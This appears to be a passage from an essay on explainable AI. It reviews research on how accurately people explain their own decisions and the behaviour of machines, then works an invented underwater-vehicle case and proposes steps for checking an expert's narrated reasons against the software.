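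Nisbett and Wilson accept that people can accurately report how they made a decision when they have been taught explicit rules for it, as with a mechanic who decides whether a car's ignition or its carburettor is at fault. They attribute this accuracy to knowledge of the rules. On that view, an actor who explains a decision correctly is often relying on that knowledge, as an insider does.

Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* that the accuracy of people's reports depends on what researchers ask for and when. People can reliably report what they are attending to at the time, but they have to infer an answer about anything they never attended to. A shopper who never noticed the position of the stockings, for example, had no memory of it to report. When people do report what they are attending to, their words can closely match their actions. In one card-sorting experiment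 that Ericsson and Simon cite, people stated their rule and then placed the card accordingly in all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

Their theory also gives a reason to be careful with experts' accounts. With practice, a skill becomes automatic and leaves only its result in awareness, so an experienced driver may have fewer steps to report than a learner. Asking for reasons adds work because the speaker may have to construct them. Even a driver asked only to name hazards must check whether each thing they notice counts as one. The instructor in London picked out the observations he thought most relevant and sometimes announced his plan only during or after the manoeuvre.

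Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, tested the theory on 24 students. Thinking aloud raised their accuracy by 20 percentage points when they chose between gambles and lowered it by 14 points when they added three numbers in their heads. Ericsson and Simon's criteria gave no reason to expect a change for the gambles, though each figure comes from only six students. When students described their thoughts just after solving a problem, they forgot or invented a substantial amount in all four tasks. The *Frogger* players also spoke after each move. Russo and colleagues recommend checking reports empirically instead of trusting a theory about when they are valid.

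Newer evidence is more favorable to introspection. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between two homes or two films, each described by nine attributes, such as a home's size. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. For the average person, the two sets of weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 in the studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. People were less accurate about the shortcuts they had used, such as considering only one attribute.

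Other participants saw all of one person's choices and earned money for working out how that person had chosen. Their answers were less accurate than the person's own report. This meets Nisbett and Wilson's proposed standard of crediting people with awareness only if their reports are more accurate than an observer's.

These findings are compatible if people can report what they deliberately weighed but not what influenced them without their noticing. Named attributes of a home are easy to weigh deliberately. A driver who brakes from habit is probably more like the shoppers with the stockings. None of this helps an onlooker, who is in the same position as the observers in the study by Morris and colleagues.

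### People explaining machines

*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) proposes that people reason about AI systems as they do about other people, by projecting their own beliefs. Its participants expected the AI to be right most of the time. They also considered the explanations they were shown, so they didn't rely on projection alone. But an onlooker who would have wanted a GPS fix before a survey, and sees the vehicle surface just then, has no reason to question the assumption that it surfaced for a fix.

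*To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align with actual model behavior?* (Prasad, Nie and colleagues, 2020) compared people's explanations with what influenced the models. The models read a passage and a statement, and decided whether the passage supports the statement, contradicts it or does neither. The explanations came from an existing dataset, for which people without special training had written statements to fool such a model. Whenever they succeeded, they explained why the right answer was right and why they thought the model had got it wrong.

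For 60 of these examples, three of the researchers marked the words that the writer of the explanation seemed to consider important. They then measured how much each word had actually influenced each model, using integrated gradients, a method that requires access to the network. Let r be the correlation between the two sets of scores for one example, and r′ the correlation when the explanation comes from a different example. The alignment score is

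tanh(average of [arctanh r − arctanh r′]),

where arctanh puts the correlations on a scale suitable for averaging and tanh converts the result back. Subtracting r′ removes any agreement that would occur with an unrelated explanation.

| Model | Alignment with people's explanations | Correct answers on the full test set |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.39 | 48.0% |
| ELECTRA-base | 0.33 | 52.3% |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.31 | 50.5% |
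| BInferSent (a recurrent network) | 0.29 | 40.0% |
| BERT-large | 0.27 | 49.2% |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.21 | 55.4% |
| ELECTRA-large | 0.20 | 58.1% |
| Bag of words | 0.04 | 35.8% |

The explanations contain only a little information about the models. Even a plain correlation of 0.39 would account for only about 15% of the variation in the words' influence. Apart from the bag-of-words model, which did badly on both, accuracy and alignment were unrelated, so people cannot necessarily explain a system that performs well.

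All the scores in the table are for the same 60 explanations, so the differences come from the models. Replacing BERT-base with RoBERTa-large would reduce the alignment by almost half, even though the explanations would sound just as convincing.

The low scores may partly reflect how alignment was measured. Researchers disagree about which method best measures a word's influence, and the explanations mixed reasons for the right answer with guesses about the model's mistake. All eight models also got all 60 examples wrong, and people may explain a model better when it is right.

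*How the Experts Do It* (Dodge, Penney and colleagues, 2017) studied how 16 professional commentators explained ten games of *StarCraft II*, as a guide to how software should explain game-playing agents. The commentators worked in pairs, and the researchers classified 1,024 of their explanations by the question each one answered. The players were human professionals, and the study did not compare the explanations with the players' own reasons. It therefore shows how experts explain a game to an audience, but not whether they are right about why a player did something.

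The study also found that commentators have more information than the players, because they can see the whole map while each player sees only part of it. Commentators often switched to a player's view to check what that player could see. A commentator who forgets to check can cite an approaching army that the player didn't know about, much as the complete-view rationales in *Frogger* could cite logs outside the agent's window.

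### Conditions for a faithful narration

Suppose an expert gives a reason after watching some missions, and an explanation system repeats it about a new mission. The repeated reason is faithful only if it was true of the missions the expert watched and is still true of the new one.

To find the true reason for a decision, the expert needs a way to distinguish it from other possible reasons. An expert with access to the model's rules can check them. An expert who has only watched the model act must have seen missions in which the possible reasons would have led to different actions. Missions in which they lead to the same action don't help, no matter how many the expert has seen.

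The expert also needs to see the same information as the system. An expert who sees more may cite something the system never received, and one who sees less may miss what triggered the decision because it doesn't appear on the chart.

An expert who has the right information must also be able to put the system's reason into words. This is easy when the reason is "the battery was below 20%". If the trigger is a weighted sum of 200 sensor readings, an expert who says that the vehicle "sensed danger" has given a different reason.

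The reason remains true only if the software and its settings have not changed. If an engineer raises the battery limit from 20% to 30%, the old explanation becomes false for some ascents.

Finally, the new mission has to resemble the missions the expert narrated. An expert who comments on recordings describes what happened in them, so even an insider may never mention the rule for leaks if no vehicle in the recordings leaked.

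| Condition | Written rules | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| The expert can rule out rival reasons | Usually, by reading the rules | Only with cases or experiments that separate them |
| The expert has the system's information | Often, because the rules name the data they use | Uncertain, because a network may use any part of its input |
| The expert can express the system's reasons | Usually, because a person wrote them | Often not, especially with images or many sensors |
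| The software is unchanged | Easy to check, and an edit shows which rules are affected | Retraining can change the response to any state |
| New missions resemble the narrated ones | Less important if the expert has covered all the rules | Essential, because behaviour elsewhere may be quite different |

Both columns have exceptions. Rules can interact in ways their author didn't foresee, and an engineer may remember the rule they meant to write instead of the one in the code. Some learned policies are very easy to explain, such as the decision tree that balances a pole with a single test.

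### A fix before the survey

This case is invented, although the expert's reason resembles one in MIRIAM's tree. A vehicle has surveyed the same stretch of seabed 30 times. The survey begins 2 km from the launch point and covers another 1.5 km. Each time, the vehicle surfaces for a GPS fix at 2 km. An expert watches the recordings and explains that the vehicle surfaces there because a survey is starting and a position fix will improve the data.

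The software makes the vehicle surface when its estimated position error reaches 20 metres, and has no rule about surveys. Under water, the vehicle works out its position from its own movements, and the estimated error grows by 10 metres for every kilometre it travels. The estimate therefore reaches 20 metres after 2 km, exactly where the survey begins. The fix at the surface resets it to zero, and the mission ends before it reaches 20 metres again.

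| Mission | Ascents if the expert is right | Ascents with the real trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded missions: survey from 2 to 3.5 km | 2 km | 2 km |
| Nearby site: survey from 1 to 2.5 km | 1 km | 2 km |
| Long transit: survey from 7 to 8.5 km | 7 km | 2, 4, 6 and 8 km |
| Transit of 5 km with no survey | None | 2 and 4 km |

On the long transit, the vehicle surfaces three times before it reaches the survey, stays down when the survey starts, and then surfaces mid-survey at 8 km. Relying on the expert's explanation could be dangerous if the operator planned a route under a shipping lane 4 km from the launch point.

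The expert's explanation was reasonable, since it fits all 30 missions and a position fix does improve survey data. But every mission went to the same site, and the chart didn't show the estimated error.

The long transit rules out the expert's reason but doesn't prove the real one. The vehicle would have made the same ascents if it surfaced after every 2 km regardless of the error, or after the time it normally takes to travel 2 km. One more run can distinguish these three triggers. Suppose the vehicle repeats the long transit at twice its normal speed, with a poorer sensor that makes the estimated error grow by 20 metres per kilometre. It would surface at 2, 4, 6 and 8 km with a distance trigger, at 4 and 8 km with a time trigger, and after every kilometre with the error trigger. However, no mission can distinguish mechanisms that always lead to the same action, as with the planner and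 the table of its stored decisions.

### How to check a narration

The case suggests a procedure that the developers of an explanation system could follow before they put an expert's reasons into it:

1. Have a second expert narrate the same recordings without hearing the first. Agreement is weak evidence, because the readers and observers in the study by Nisbett and Bellows agreed about what makes an applicant likeable and were both wrong. Disagreement is more useful, since it supplies a rival reason to test. The second expert should preferably have a different background, and the two shouldn't work together as *StarCraft* commentators do.

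2. Turn each reason into predictions about missions that neither expert has seen, and write them down before looking at the results. "It will surface when the survey starts" can turn out to be false. "It will surface when it needs a fix" can't, unless the expert says how to tell when it needs one. Even 30 correct predictions out of 30 are compatible with an error rate of nearly 10% on missions of the same kind.

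3. Choose missions in which the rival reasons predict different actions, and run them in a simulator or at sea. An investigator who has only logs can search them for missions that happen to separate the reasons, for example because somebody cancelled a survey after launch.

4. Compare the reasons with the software. If it uses written rules, count how often the expert's reason matches the rule that triggered the ascent, which the studies of MIRIAM didn't do. If it uses a network, query it with the same state with and without an approaching survey, and see whether the action changes.

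5. Repeat the checks after every update. The missions from step 3 are worth keeping for this purpose. After a change to one rule, developers can begin with the reasons that depend on it, but after retraining a network they have to check them all.

An expert can still be useful when the developers can read the real trigger in the software. A record of which rule fired doesn't show an operator why anyone would want a vehicle to behave that way, and a vehicle under water may not be able to send the record until it surfaces. The manufacturer can check the expert's reasons against a sample of ascents, and operators can then use those reasons during missions.

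If the manufacturer won't allow access to the software, only the first three steps can be carried out and repeated after updates. An explanation system could mark each reason it gives operators as confirmed in the software, supported by missions that ruled out the known alternatives, or based only on the expert's judgement. In the invented case, "because a survey is starting" would have been marked as based only on the expert's judgement until the first long transit.
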